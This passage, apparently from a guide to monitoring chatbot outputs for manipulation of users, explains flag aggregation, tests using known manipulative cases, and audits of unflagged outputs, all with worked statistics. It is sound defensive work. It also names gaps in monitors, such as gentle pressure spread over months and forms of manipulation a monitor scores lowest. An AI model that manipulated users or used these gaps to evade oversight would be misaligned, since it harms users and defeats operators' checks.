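Cunningham and colleagues used a moving average to handle a similar problem in long inputs. Each new value is half the latest score plus half the previous value, and the monitor keeps the highest value. In the 50-reply conversation, the value would climb from 0.1 to 0.5, 0.7 and then 0.8. In the biological weapons tests, the moving average did much better than a plain average, which performed worse than even the smallest dedicated classifier. The moving average would still miss gentle pressure spread evenly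 over months, since no stretch of the conversation would stand out.

An operator can also add up the flags for each user. At a threshold of 2.5 and the usual prevalence of 0.1%, a user who receives 100 replies will have at least one flagged about half the time, but five or more only about seven times in 10,000. If 20 of the 100 replies were manipulative, the monitor would flag about 14. Opening a case only after five flags would avoid cases for nearly all ordinary users and still catch sustained manipulation.

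That calculation assumes that false flags occur at random. But a novelist writing a con artist's dialogue may get five flags in an afternoon because the monitor repeats the same mistake. A rule based on counts also misses a single severely harmful reply, so flags for severe cases need to reach a reviewer immediately. Recording each user's flags also raises privacy questions that judging replies one at a time largely avoids.

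Combining flags by model version avoids most of those questions. Suppose an update raises the prevalence of manipulation from 0.1% to 0.3%. At a threshold of 3.5, the monitor would raise about 116 flags per 100,000 outputs instead of 54, an increase far too large to be chance. The operator would know that something had changed before anyone opened a flag. Reviewers would then need to read only a sample to find out whether the chatbot had become more manipulative or more people were using it to write fiction.

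### Testing the system with known cases

Airports test their baggage screeners by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. An operator can do the same with known manipulative conversations. Inserting them into the review queue tests only the reviewers, so an operator who wants to test the whole system, including whether conversations reach the monitor, has to insert them at the start.

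Suppose an operator tests a monitoring system on 100 known cases of manipulation. The first stage flags 93, the second passes 83 of those to the queue, and reviewers uphold 60. The system's sensitivity is 60%, but testing only the first stage would give 93%. Anthropic corrected its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on this point three days after publication, clarifying that its testers had tried to find failures in one key component of its monitoring system, not in the system as a whole.

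Known cases are less useful for judging individual reviewers. A reviewer who opens 96 flags a day, plus two known cases, would take five weeks to accumulate 50 known cases. Upholding 40 of them would suggest a sensitivity of 80%, but the true figure could plausibly be between 67% and 89%. For a team of ten, the 500 combined cases would narrow that range to 76% to 83%. The operator could therefore detect a moderate decline across the team, but only a steep one in a single reviewer.

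Known cases used as tests also have to be as subtle as real ones. Examples written as tests are often blatant, so real cases that reviewers nearly missed work better, once someone has removed the personal details.

### Auditing outputs that the monitor didn't flag

Operators can use known cases to test how well a monitor catches the kinds of manipulation they already know about. To look for other kinds, someone has to read outputs that the monitor let through.

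A random sample gives only a rough estimate of how many manipulative outputs a monitor misses. At a threshold of 2.5, the monitor misses 309, or about one in every 3,200 outputs it doesn't flag. Auditing 3,000 unflagged outputs would take 250 hours and could easily find none. That result would still be consistent with a miss rate of up to about 0.1% of unflagged outputs, or nearly 1,000 misses, which is more than the 691 the monitor catches.

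The operator can learn more by concentrating audits on outputs that scored just below the threshold. In the example, about one in 250 outputs scoring between 1.5 and 2.5 is a miss, and these account for 242 of the 309 misses. Auditing 2,000 outputs from that range would take 167 hours and find about eight misses. Since the sample covers about one in 30 of the outputs in the range, eight misses would imply a total of about 240, though the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 100 to 480.

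Real misses may not cluster just below the threshold as they do in the bell-curve example. Without a definition, GPT-5.4 missed nearly all of the strategic vagueness in Srivastav and colleagues' test. A monitor that doesn't recognise a form of manipulation may give it the lowest possible score. A different detector could search the low-scoring outputs and pass anything suspicious to a person, which would reduce the reviewers' work. But it would find only what it can recognise, so people should also read a small random sample that no detector has filtered, even if most turn out to be harmless.
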